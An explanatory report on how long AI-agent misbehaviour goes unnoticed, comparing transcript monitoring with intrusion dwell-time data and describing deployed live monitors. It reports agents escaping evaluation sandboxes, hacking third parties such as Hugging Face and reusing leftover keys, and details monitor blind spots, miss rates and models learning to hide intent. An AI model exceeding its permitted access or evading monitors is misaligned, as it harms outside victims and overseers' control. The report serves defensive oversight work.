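# How Long Misbehaviour by AI Agents Goes Unnoticed When It Is Found Only in the Logs

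## What detection latency is and how it is measured

Detection latency is the time from an AI agent's first misbehaviour to the moment a responsible person recognises it as misbehaviour. In August 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into a third party's computer systems during a test in January, a latency of about seven months. Computer-security firms measure something similar for human intruders, which they call dwell time. Latency matters because it limits what people can do about the misbehaviour. An engineer who learns of a break-in while it is happening can cut the connection, but after seven months it is too late to stop the intrusion, though the engineer can still warn the victim and look for similar cases.

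### Agents, runs and transcripts

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or browser. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model makes one decision after another in a loop while surrounding software, called a scaffold, manages its tools and context. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from first instruction to end. The runs behind the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 each took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, and one included more than 2,000 separate actions.

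Developers often place agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep their actions from reaching outside systems. Sandboxes sometimes fail. In the incidents of 2026, some agents reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, and others by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

The transcript of a run is its stored record, which contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), the tool calls and their results. Dubois and colleagues use "log" more broadly, for records that also include timestamps, token counts and error codes. Timestamps are needed to work out how long a bad action went unnoticed. Misbehaviour means any action that breaks the rules set for the agent or harms somebody, including an attack on a real company that the agent believes is part of an exercise.

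### How misbehaviour comes to light

A live monitor checks an agent's actions during the run and may block them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one the company built after its July incidents. A classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

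An anomaly alert is a warning that network, account or system activity differs from what is expected. It does not depend on the transcript, so tools designed to catch human intruders can produce it. In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. OpenAI traces its response to an anomaly alert triggered by an unusual pattern of identity-related calls from accounts tied to an internal software server.

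A retrospective audit is a one-off search of stored transcripts for misbehaviour that people missed when it happened. Somebody has to decide to run one, often because of something that happened outside the organisation. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports an audit that the company began two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

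An offline monitor automatically checks transcripts after the agent has acted. It runs routinely, unlike an audit, but too late to block anything it reads, unlike a live monitor. All three can use the same technology. Dubois and colleagues call any automated method for finding patterns in logs a scanner, and note that it can work in real time or afterwards. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, according to IT Brief Australia. Anthropic also had an offline monitor for internal agents, but until the summer of 2026 the company generally gave evaluation runs less attention, reviewing a sample of those transcripts after the fact.

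### The intervals that make up the delay

Six moments divide the delay into parts:

- t₀, the first bad action
- t₁, the first trace of it in a record
- t₂, the first signal, such as a monitor's flag or an alert
- t₃, recognition by someone able to act
- t₄, containment, when the activity stops
- t₅, notice to those harmed

The total delay is the sum of the five intervals between them:

t₅ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃) + (t₅ − t₄)

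Detection latency is the sum of the first three terms, and the fourth is the containment time. The methods act on different terms, so a method that shortens one may leave the others unchanged.

| Interval | Live monitor | Anomaly alert | Offline monitor | Retrospective audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action to trace | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Trace to signal | Cuts it to moments | Shortens it if the action disturbs networks or accounts | Cuts it to the length of the review schedule | Ends an interval that might have stayed open |
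| Signal to recognition | Shortens it if the monitor also alerts a person | Depends on whoever is on call | Depends on filtering and reviewers | Often short, because staff are waiting for results |
| Recognition to containment | Can make it unnecessary by blocking | Helps only if staff respond | Usually too late for the run itself | Usually too late for the run itself |
| Containment to notice | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Can identify whom to notify |

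Only better record-keeping can shorten the first interval, because none of these methods can detect misbehaviour that left no trace. The last interval depends mainly on how an organisation handles incidents, and it can matter a good deal to the victims. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations its models had attacked, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusion themselves.

The moments do not always come in this order. OpenAI's alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. They did not find evidence linking their agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face until 20 July, and they told the company the same day. Containment therefore began before they recognised the harm to Hugging Face. In this case the fourth term is negative, and the terms still add up to the correct total.

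The end of a run also does not always contain the misbehaviour, because later agents can use what the run left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found signing-key material and code that earlier agents had left on the software server, and used them to regain administrator access.

The choice of starting point can change the result even more. In OpenAI's chronology, an agent first tried and failed to break through the software server on 8 May. Agents first used a flaw in that server to reach the internet on 26 May, and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Counting to 20 July, the latency is 73, 55 or 9 days, depending on which act is the starting point. All three figures are defensible, but a published latency means little unless its author says which act it is counted from.

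Latency can also be measured in steps rather than calendar time. *StepShield* (2026), a framework for testing monitors, marks the step at which a run departs from acceptable behaviour and scores monitors on when they react. In its example of early detection, the monitor identifies the rogue step within three steps of the departure. Counting steps makes sense for a live monitor because an agent can do irreversible damage in a single action. The paper opens with the case of a coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025. The framework also separates early detection from premature false alarms, so an alarm raised while the agent is still behaving properly is an error even if the agent misbehaves later.

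### Why a signal is not yet a detection

A signal can be entirely automatic, such as a score crossing a threshold or an entry appearing in a queue. Detection requires somebody to see the signal, recognise it as a sign of misbehaviour and be able to respond, and any of these can fail independently.

On 27 June, three weeks before the alert that led to OpenAI's response, one of the company's security tools warned of a port sweep, a search for open network services, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation that were using the software server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. Staff had therefore seen the signal and understood much of its cause, but had not judged it serious enough to act on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports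 several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Agents gained administrator rights on the server on the evening of 26 June. The detection latency is about a day at most if the next day's alert counts as detection, but nine days if detection means responders recognising an administrator-level compromise, which they did on 5 July. The second figure is more useful because the agents kept their access in the meantime.

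Signals can also get lost before any person sees them. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described two incidents in which its model Claude Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage of the offline monitor flagged both incidents, but the later stage, which decides what researchers see, did not pass them on, probably because it was designed to focus on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. A company that counted automatic flags as detections would record a short latency for both incidents, even though its monitoring never brought them to anyone's attention.

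*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring this stretch separately as "time-to-review-and-patch", the delay on the human side after a monitor has correctly flagged a problem. In the notation above, it runs roughly from t₂ to t₄. Agents remain free to act throughout, and the paper argues that because they work faster than people, even a couple of hours could have severe consequences. It also suggests that governments could treat a lengthening delay as a warning that reviewers are under strain.

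An automatic block may prevent the harm with no human involved, but there is still reason to measure detection latency until a person recognises the misbehaviour. The block does not show why the agent tried the action, whether it will try another route or whether other runs have the same problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends that companies separately report the flags that AI agents resolve without human review, which keeps containment distinct from detection.

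### The cases nobody finds

Detection latency can be measured only for misbehaviour that somebody eventually finds. The latency of an undiscovered case is at least the time since it happened, but nobody can record it, so averages over known cases can be badly misleading.

Average detection latency can rise sharply when oversight improves, because a more thorough search finds older cases. Suppose agents misbehave ten times, and a live monitor catches six episodes within a minute and misses four. The average latency of the known cases is under a minute. If an audit then finds the other four, each 200 days old, the average jumps to 80 days. Something similar happened at Anthropic. Its earliest known incident was one from April, until the August search found the one from January. The longest known delay roughly doubled because the company had looked further.

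A better measure is the share of all episodes, found or not, that somebody detects within a given number of days. In the invented example, this share is 60 per cent after one day, both before and after the audit, and the audit raises the share found by day 200 from 60 to 100 per cent. Nobody knows how many real episodes there have been, so the share cannot be calculated directly. Developers can partly get around this by planting artificial episodes and recording how many are detected, and when. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of such synthetic attacks that reaches human review, along with the time between an attack and its detection. Both numbers are needed because a short lag is not reassuring if few attacks are found. Even a good result on planted episodes applies to real ones only as far as the two are similar.

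### The average wait under periodic review

For an offline monitor that works to a schedule, simple arithmetic gives the expected delay. Suppose that a team reviews all new transcripts every T days, and that a bad action is equally likely at any moment between two reviews. If it happens s days after the last review, it waits T − s days for the next one. The wait can be anything from zero to T, with every value equally likely, so the average is T/2. Processing the transcripts takes a further p days, and escalation to someone able to act takes e days:

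average latency = T/2 + p + e

The longest possible latency is T + p + e, the review interval plus the processing and escalation times. With a weekly review, half a day of processing and one day of escalation, the average latency is 3.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 5 days and the maximum is 8.5 days. Daily review reduces the average to 2 days. Going from daily to hourly review saves less than another half-day, because processing and escalation still take a day and a half. Beyond a certain point, a company gains more from faster escalation than from more frequent reviews.

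The formula assumes that bad actions are spread evenly over time. If a developer starts its riskiest evaluations just after each weekly review, the wait will be close to seven days instead of three and a half. The formula also assumes that the review catches everything. If each review catches a given bad episode with probability r, and the team rereads missed transcripts each week with the same independent chance of success, the average number of failed reviews is (1 − r)/r, which adds T(1 − r)/r days. At r = 0.5 that is one more week. Real monitors are likely to do worse, since a scanner that misses a transcript once tends to miss it again, and a routine that covers only new transcripts leaves missed cases undetected unless someone later audits the old ones.

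A weekly review is too slow to interrupt a run that lasts one day, a length well within the range of the Anthropic incidents. If a bad action occurs at a random point in the run, twelve hours remain on average, and the chance that a weekly review begins in that time is one in fourteen. Even if one does, the run ends before anyone can step in, because processing and escalation take a day and a half. If the team reviews only finished transcripts, the average latency rises to five and a half days, five of which fall after the run has ended. A developer that starts one such run every day will have started about five more in the same faulty environment by the time the misbehaviour is found. The weekly review can still protect later runs, but the run in which the misbehaviour occurs can be interrupted only if the signal, the human decision and the order to stop all come before it ends.

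## Dwell time: what computer-intrusion data show

For more than a decade, security firms have measured how long human intruders go unnoticed, and their figures are the nearest we have to a baseline for AI agents. The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median intruder in 2025 was present for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days in 2024. This figure should be read with caution because it depends heavily on which intrusions reach Mandiant and on how many attackers reveal themselves.

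### How Mandiant computes the figure

Mandiant defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before detection. The 2026 edition of its report covers targeted attacks that the firm identified in its own investigations in 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours. The median dwell time is the middle value when the cases are sorted by length.

A median suits these data because a few intrusions last far longer than the rest. In 2025, 41.5 per cent of intrusions were detected within a week and another 20.1 per cent within a month. Detection took between one and six months in 26.7 per cent of cases, between six months and a year in 5.6 per cent, and more than a year in 6 per cent. Even if every intrusion had lasted only the minimum for its band, the mean would be about 45 days, and the cases of more than a year would account for over half of it. A few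 more intrusions of that length can therefore raise the mean considerably with little effect on the median.

The median doesn't show how slow the slow cases are. In 2025, median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime.

Mandiant also records how each victim first learned of the intrusion. In 2025, 52 per cent of organisations found the evidence themselves, after a median of 9 days. Outsiders such as police forces and security companies alerted 34 per cent, after about 25 days. The remaining 14 per cent heard from the attacker, usually through a ransom note, after 7 days. Mandiant's long-run chart has only two categories, with attackers' notices included in the external one, so the external share for 2025 sometimes appears as 48 per cent.

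| Year | Median dwell time, all cases (days) | Median when the victim found it (days) | Share that victims found themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 53% |
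| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 52% |

The median dwell time fell from more than a year to under two weeks, but not because victims became steadily better at finding intruders themselves. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of intrusions that victims found themselves fell from 62 to 37 per cent, while the overall median dropped from 101 days to 16.

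### Attackers who announce themselves

Ransomware is part of the explanation. A spy wants to stay hidden, whereas an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid. That contact ends the dwell time, and the case enters the statistics as a quick detection even if the victim's security tools never raised an alarm.

The effect was largest in 2020, which in Mandiant's data ran from October 2019 to September 2020. The overall median fell from 56 days to 24 that year, while ransomware's share of investigations rose from 14 to 25 per cent. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* reports that the median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else. The second figure is still below the 56 days for all cases in 2019, so other intrusions probably came to light sooner. Including ransomware lowers the 2020 median from 45 days to 24, so roughly two-thirds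 of the fall could have happened without any improvement in detection.

An invented example isolates the mechanism. Suppose that ransomware intrusions last between 0 and 10 days and all others between 0 and 90, with every length in each range equally likely. The two medians are 5 and 45 days. If q is the share of ransomware cases, the overall median m (as long as it is above 10 days) satisfies

q + (1 − q) × m/90 = 1/2

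The median is 38 days at q = 0.14 and 30 days at q = 0.25. It falls by eight days even though defenders in this example are equally fast in both cases.

The regional figures for 2020 fit this account. In the Americas, where more than 27 per cent of cases involved ransomware, the median dwell time fell from 60 days to 17. In the Asia-Pacific region, ransomware cases became less common and the median rose from 54 days to 76. Mandiant said the number of ransomware investigations had "undoubtedly" driven the median down.

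By the time a ransom note appears, the attacker has usually encrypted or stolen the data, so a short dwell time of this kind is not good news for the victim. In the 2021 figures, the median was again 5 days for ransomware, against 36 for other cases. Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* reports that Steven Stone of Mandiant thought the faster detection might simply be due to the ransomware activating. SecurityWeek, covering the same data, went further and argued that dwell time has no consistent correlation with the effect of a breach.

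By 2025 ransomware had less effect on overall dwell times. It made up 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, with a median dwell time of 9 days, and in 44 per cent of those cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Excluding ransomware would barely change the overall distribution, lowering the share of intrusions discovered within a week from 41.5 to 40.5 per cent.

The mix of cases has since begun to raise the median instead. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the attackers that Mandiant encountered in 2025, double their share in 2024. The firm attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. The median fell by a day in cases where victims found the intruder themselves, so the overall rise is weak evidence that defenders got worse.

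### Which intrusions get counted

Mandiant, like an AI developer, can count only the cases that somebody discovers. Its 2025 figures leave out attackers who broke in that year and are still hidden, so the published median underestimates the median dwell time for all intrusions.

Dwell-time figures also rise when defenders search more thoroughly, as Anthropic's longest known delay did in August. In 2017 the median dwell time for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, explained that the firm's cases that year included a growing number of old intrusions, some active for several hundred days (Bisson, 2018). He called finding them "obviously a positive development", though one that increases the dwell-time statistic.

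A second bias works in the opposite direction, because organisations call in an incident-response firm when they have a serious problem they cannot handle alone. If a company's own staff notice a stolen password and lock the account within the hour, they have little reason to hire Mandiant, and the case never enters the sample. Mandiant's clients also differ from organisations in general. The high-tech and financial sectors accounted for almost a third of the 2025 investigations, and a change in the client list could alter the median even if no organisation had become faster or slower at detecting intruders.

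The start date can also be uncertain, because investigators have to infer it from the evidence that survives. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the executive edition, describes intrusions with a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM that lasted 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intrusion, the record of how the attacker got in had been gone for most of a year. If the oldest surviving trace is later than the actual break-in, the measured dwell time is too short.

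### Other measures of the same delay

IBM sponsors a separate series, for which the Ponemon Institute interviews people at organisations that have had a data breach. The latest edition covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average at 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. The total rose to 247 days, the first increase after five years of improvement, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

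IBM's figure of 183 days is thirteen times Mandiant's 14, for nearly the same period. Much of the gap arises because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. Mandiant does not publish a mean, but its dwell-time bands imply one between 45 and about 190 days, depending on where in each band the cases fall. IBM's figure is near the top of that range, so the choice of average probably does not explain the whole gap.

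The samples differ as well. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) draws on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with executives, IT staff and others who knew about the breach. It excludes very small and very large cases, leaving breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. An intrusion that put nobody's records at risk would not qualify, though Mandiant might well investigate it. IBM also relies on what the interviewees know, whereas Mandiant's consultants examine the affected systems.

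The two series give fairly similar figures for who finds breaches. In IBM's 2025 edition, the organisation's own security teams and tools found 50 per cent, outsiders found 31 per cent and attackers disclosed 19 per cent. Breaches announced by the attacker are the quickest to be discovered in Mandiant's data, but in IBM's they took longer to identify than those that security teams found, at 183 days against 172. A likely reason is that thieves who only copy data can wait before making demands. Mandiant describes a campaign in the first half of 2025 in which the ransom notes arrived so long after the thefts that its analysts track the extortion as a separate cluster of activity.

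In *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, Xu and Nguyen (2022) analysed 2,123 breach notices that organisations had filed with California's attorney general between 2012 and 2020. The median time from breach to identification was 20 days and the mean was 102. About 18 per cent of organisations identified the breach on the day it happened, while the slowest took 3,140 days. Xu and Nguyen conclude that the mean is an unreliable measure of this risk.

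The yearly medians from the California notices do not show the decline that Mandiant reports. The California figure was 0 days in 2012, 36 in 2018 and 21 in 2020, while Mandiant's fell from 243 to 24 over the same eight years. The notices cover a wider range of events, including accidents such as a university leaving confidential research files open to a charity's staff, and more than a third of them lack one of the two dates needed for the calculation. Even so, the lack of a clear trend suggests that Mandiant's decline is due in good part to the kinds of attack its consultants see, and should not be taken as the rate at which organisations in general have improved.

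### How far the comparison with agents holds

An AI developer has a large advantage over the defender of a network. Intruders try to leave little evidence, and Mandiant found signs that they had removed traces in about a quarter of its 2025 investigations. Some stay on routers and similar devices that cannot run standard monitoring software. The AI developer, by contrast, owns the environment and has the transcript, so an investigator can often find the first bad action and its exact time by reading the transcript.

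That advantage helps only once somebody reads the transcript. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, although it had the record throughout. Only 12 per cent of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data went unnoticed for more than six months. Network defenders are often slow because the evidence is hidden or missing, but a developer can be just as slow when the evidence is in its own storage. An outside organisation that an agent attacks has no transcript, so it is in the same position as any other victim of an intrusion.

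Detecting an intruder within 14 days is a respectable result for a network defender, but that is long enough for nine consecutive agent runs of 34 hours, the length of the longest run behind Anthropic's incidents. A human intruder typically stays until someone removes them, so finding the intruder after 14 days instead of 200 spares the victim 186 days of exposure. An agent's run ends by itself, so if it lasts a day, the same improvement in detection prevents none of the damage done in that run, though it can still help the victim and reduce harm in later runs. The two situations are more alike when an agent leaves behind stolen credentials or a way back in, as happened at OpenAI, because the exposure then continues after the run.

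The ransomware cases that shorten Mandiant's median are a poor guide to agents, because ransomware attackers announce themselves, while an agent that breaks a rule during a task gains nothing by telling the developer. The North Korean IT workers are a better comparison. Like an agent, they have legitimate accounts and do at least some of the work they were given, and employers took a median of 122 days to find them out. But they hide deliberately, while an agent may describe exactly what it is doing in its chain of thought. The figure illustrates how long misuse of legitimate access can last when nobody is looking in the right place, but it is not a forecast for agents.

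Several lessons from network defence still apply despite these differences, including the need to take minor alerts seriously. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which then carries out the serious attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority warnings. The reasoning applies at least as strongly to agents, which can go from a harmless-looking network scan to a serious intrusion without waiting for anyone.

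Automation seems to speed up detection, although the evidence is only a correlation. In IBM's 2025 edition, organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security took an average of 153 days to identify a breach, compared with 212 days for those that used none. The heavy users probably also have bigger budgets and better staff, so the tools may explain only part of the difference.

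Developers who publish latency figures could also avoid the weaknesses of the dwell-time statistics by giving a separate distribution for each method of discovery. A single median would mix cases that a monitor caught in seconds with cases that an audit found months later, and it would shift whenever the proportions changed. Separate distributions would be much harder to misread, particularly if the developer also stated how many runs it had searched.

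Mandiant advises organisations to keep logs for well over 90 days and to send them to a central store immediately, so that an intruder who takes over a machine cannot destroy the evidence. A developer that deleted its transcripts after 90 days could not have found a January incident in August, even with a good search.

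## Live monitors that check actions as they happen

A live monitor can act during the run, unlike a later search of the logs, and some can stop a harmful action before it takes effect. AI companies already use these monitors widely in their coding products, where most published tests suggest they catch the large majority of dangerous actions. No live monitor was running on the evaluations behind the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

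### From a proposed action to a decision

An agent acts by proposing a tool call, such as a shell command, which the surrounding software executes. A blocking monitor checks each call before the software executes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode lets it work without asking the user to approve each command.

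Suppose the agent hits a login error and begins searching the machine for other access tokens, an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log. The check then runs as follows:

1. The software applies fixed rules. Reading files and editing the project's own code go ahead at once, because they change nothing or are easy to undo. Most other actions, including this search, go to a classifier.
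2. The classifier, itself a language model, gives a one-word answer on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again and reasons it through. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
4. If the answer is still yes, the command does not run. The agent receives the refusal and the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
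5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The classifier has to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, including the search for tokens, even though that might help with the task.

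Agents that delegate work need extra checks. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so every task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when it reports back.

### What the monitor reads

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In the company's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. The classifier missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Without the removed material, if an agent cancels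 a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

Other monitors read the chain of thought, which can reveal the purpose of an action that looks harmless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But an agent with a mistaken belief may pass it on to the monitor, as happened when Anthropic later ran an offline monitor on one of its own incidents. The two kinds of monitor fail in different circumstances, so a developer benefits from using both.

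Monitoring during training may also teach a model to evade the monitor instead of to stop misbehaving. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. When Anthropic extended its new escape classifier to training in August 2026, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion.

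### Holding an action or reading along

Some monitors hold an action until they have cleared it, while others let it run and alert somebody afterwards. The difference matters most for irreversible actions. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A monitor that only sent alerts afterwards would have alerted staff too late to save the jobs.

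Reading along can still shorten an attack that takes hours. OpenAI's new procedure sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and gives them another 30 minutes to clear the flag or pause the activity. If the monitor takes f minutes to flag an action, then

time from action to pause ≤ f + 30 + 30 minutes

provided that everyone meets the targets. The chronology of the Hugging Face intrusion shows what that hour could and could not have prevented. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent tricked one of Hugging Face's servers into disclosing its internal configuration. Stolen credentials were on the agents' shared message board 26 minutes later, but the agents did not run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07. Even with an instant flag, a pause at 05:38 would have come too late to protect the credentials. It would still have come more than ten hours before the agents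 began to take control of the servers.

### Three deployed designs

| | Anthropic's escape classifier | Claude Code auto mode | OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Evaluations and, in modified form, some training | Coding sessions | Training, evaluations and internal coding |
| Does it hold the action? | Yes | Yes, unless a fixed rule allows it | No |
| What follows a flag | The run ends | The agent continues without that action | Staff can end or pause the activity |
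| When a person hears | At the time of the block | After repeated refusals | Within 30 minutes, as a goal |

Anthropic's escape classifier is the strictest of these designs. It reacts to attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and also when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access, the fault behind the company's own incidents. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to end any run that exceeds its permitted scope.

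Auto mode can be more lenient because a refusal in an ordinary coding session is rarely an emergency. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that system's workload with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, where no review was necessary. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

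In that design, the reviewer considers an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request, or misbehave inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks its actions. They recommend monitoring the chain of thought as well.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring has a wider reach. It looks for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards, and OpenAI aims to cover every workload where a model has access to tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity. The 30-minute goal for notification starts when the monitor raises concern, so any delay in reading the transcript is additional.

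### How often they are wrong

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for auto mode. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the full system missed 5.7 per cent.

The 17 per cent figure rests on only 52 real actions, of which the monitor missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

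In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same mistake can let several dangerous steps through, so each step is not necessarily an independent chance to catch the agent.

Human approval is a poor alternative for routine work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They might have taken more care on their own projects,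 but Claude Code's real users approve 97 per cent of the requests they see.

Results on other test sets vary widely. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial misbehaviour designed to evade it, the classifier missed 12 per cent of cases, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Codex's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 ambiguous situations in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. Deliberately ambiguous cases are harder than ordinary work, but they resemble the misunderstandings about consent that Anthropic found in its own data.

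The evidence is weaker for the two systems most relevant to the 2026 incidents. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate. OpenAI's incident report contains no error rates for its expanded chain-of-thought monitoring either.

### The costs of checking every action

A false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent sounds negligible, but agents take a great many actions. If each of n harmless actions has the same independent chance f of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run is

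1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At auto mode's false-alarm rate, a run of 2,000 actions, about the length of one of the runs behind Anthropic's incidents, would almost certainly produce a false alarm, and the expected number is eight. An agent that can continue after a refusal loses little time, but a monitor that ended the run at the first alarm would stop almost every run of this length. To end no more than 1 per cent of such runs by mistake, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 200,000 actions. Such a monitor has to detect something much narrower than risky behaviour in general, as Anthropic's escape classifier does.

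False alarms also use up people's attention. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor has auto mode's error rates. For every 10,000 actions, it would on average raise about 40 false alarms and catch 0.83 dangerous actions, so about one alarm in fifty would be real. Staff who had to investigate every alarm would soon expect the next one to be false. In a related setting, Anthropic has seen human reviewers wrongly dismiss some automated warnings about flawed training environments and leave the environments in use for too long.

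In auto mode, checking each action takes a modest amount of computing. The second stage runs only on actions the first has flagged, and it can reuse most of the first stage's processing. Anthropic describes the overhead as a small number of extra tokens per tool call and has stopped charging for it on several plans. The total can still be noticeable. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer on OpenAI's forum complained that automatic reviews made up a surprisingly large share of the 12,092 model turns on the organisation's account in a month.

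Each check also makes the agent wait. If a check took five seconds, reviewing all 2,000 actions in a run would add nearly three hours. Reviewing only the 7.2 per cent that left the sandbox in OpenAI's example would add 12 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review is slower than giving an agent full access. It still saves time compared with asking a person, because Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often.

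### Why the evaluations ran without them

Both companies had deliberately switched off some safeguards in the cybersecurity evaluations where the incidents happened. These evaluations measure how well a model can hack, so a classifier that blocks hacking would end the test. OpenAI ran its evaluation without the classifiers that prevent high-risk cyber activity in its products. Anthropic does not use its cyber classifiers or auto mode in such evaluations because they flag too much. The instructions for a capture-the-flag task are enough to trigger its cyber classifiers.

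This explains why the companies removed the filters against hacking, but not why they had no monitor looking for agents that left the exercise. A monitor given the permitted targets can ignore an attack on the practice machine and still stop one on a real company. The companies had relied on the sandbox instead. Anthropic concedes that it depended largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and that its monitoring work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for some time, but had focused more on internal coding than on research workloads.

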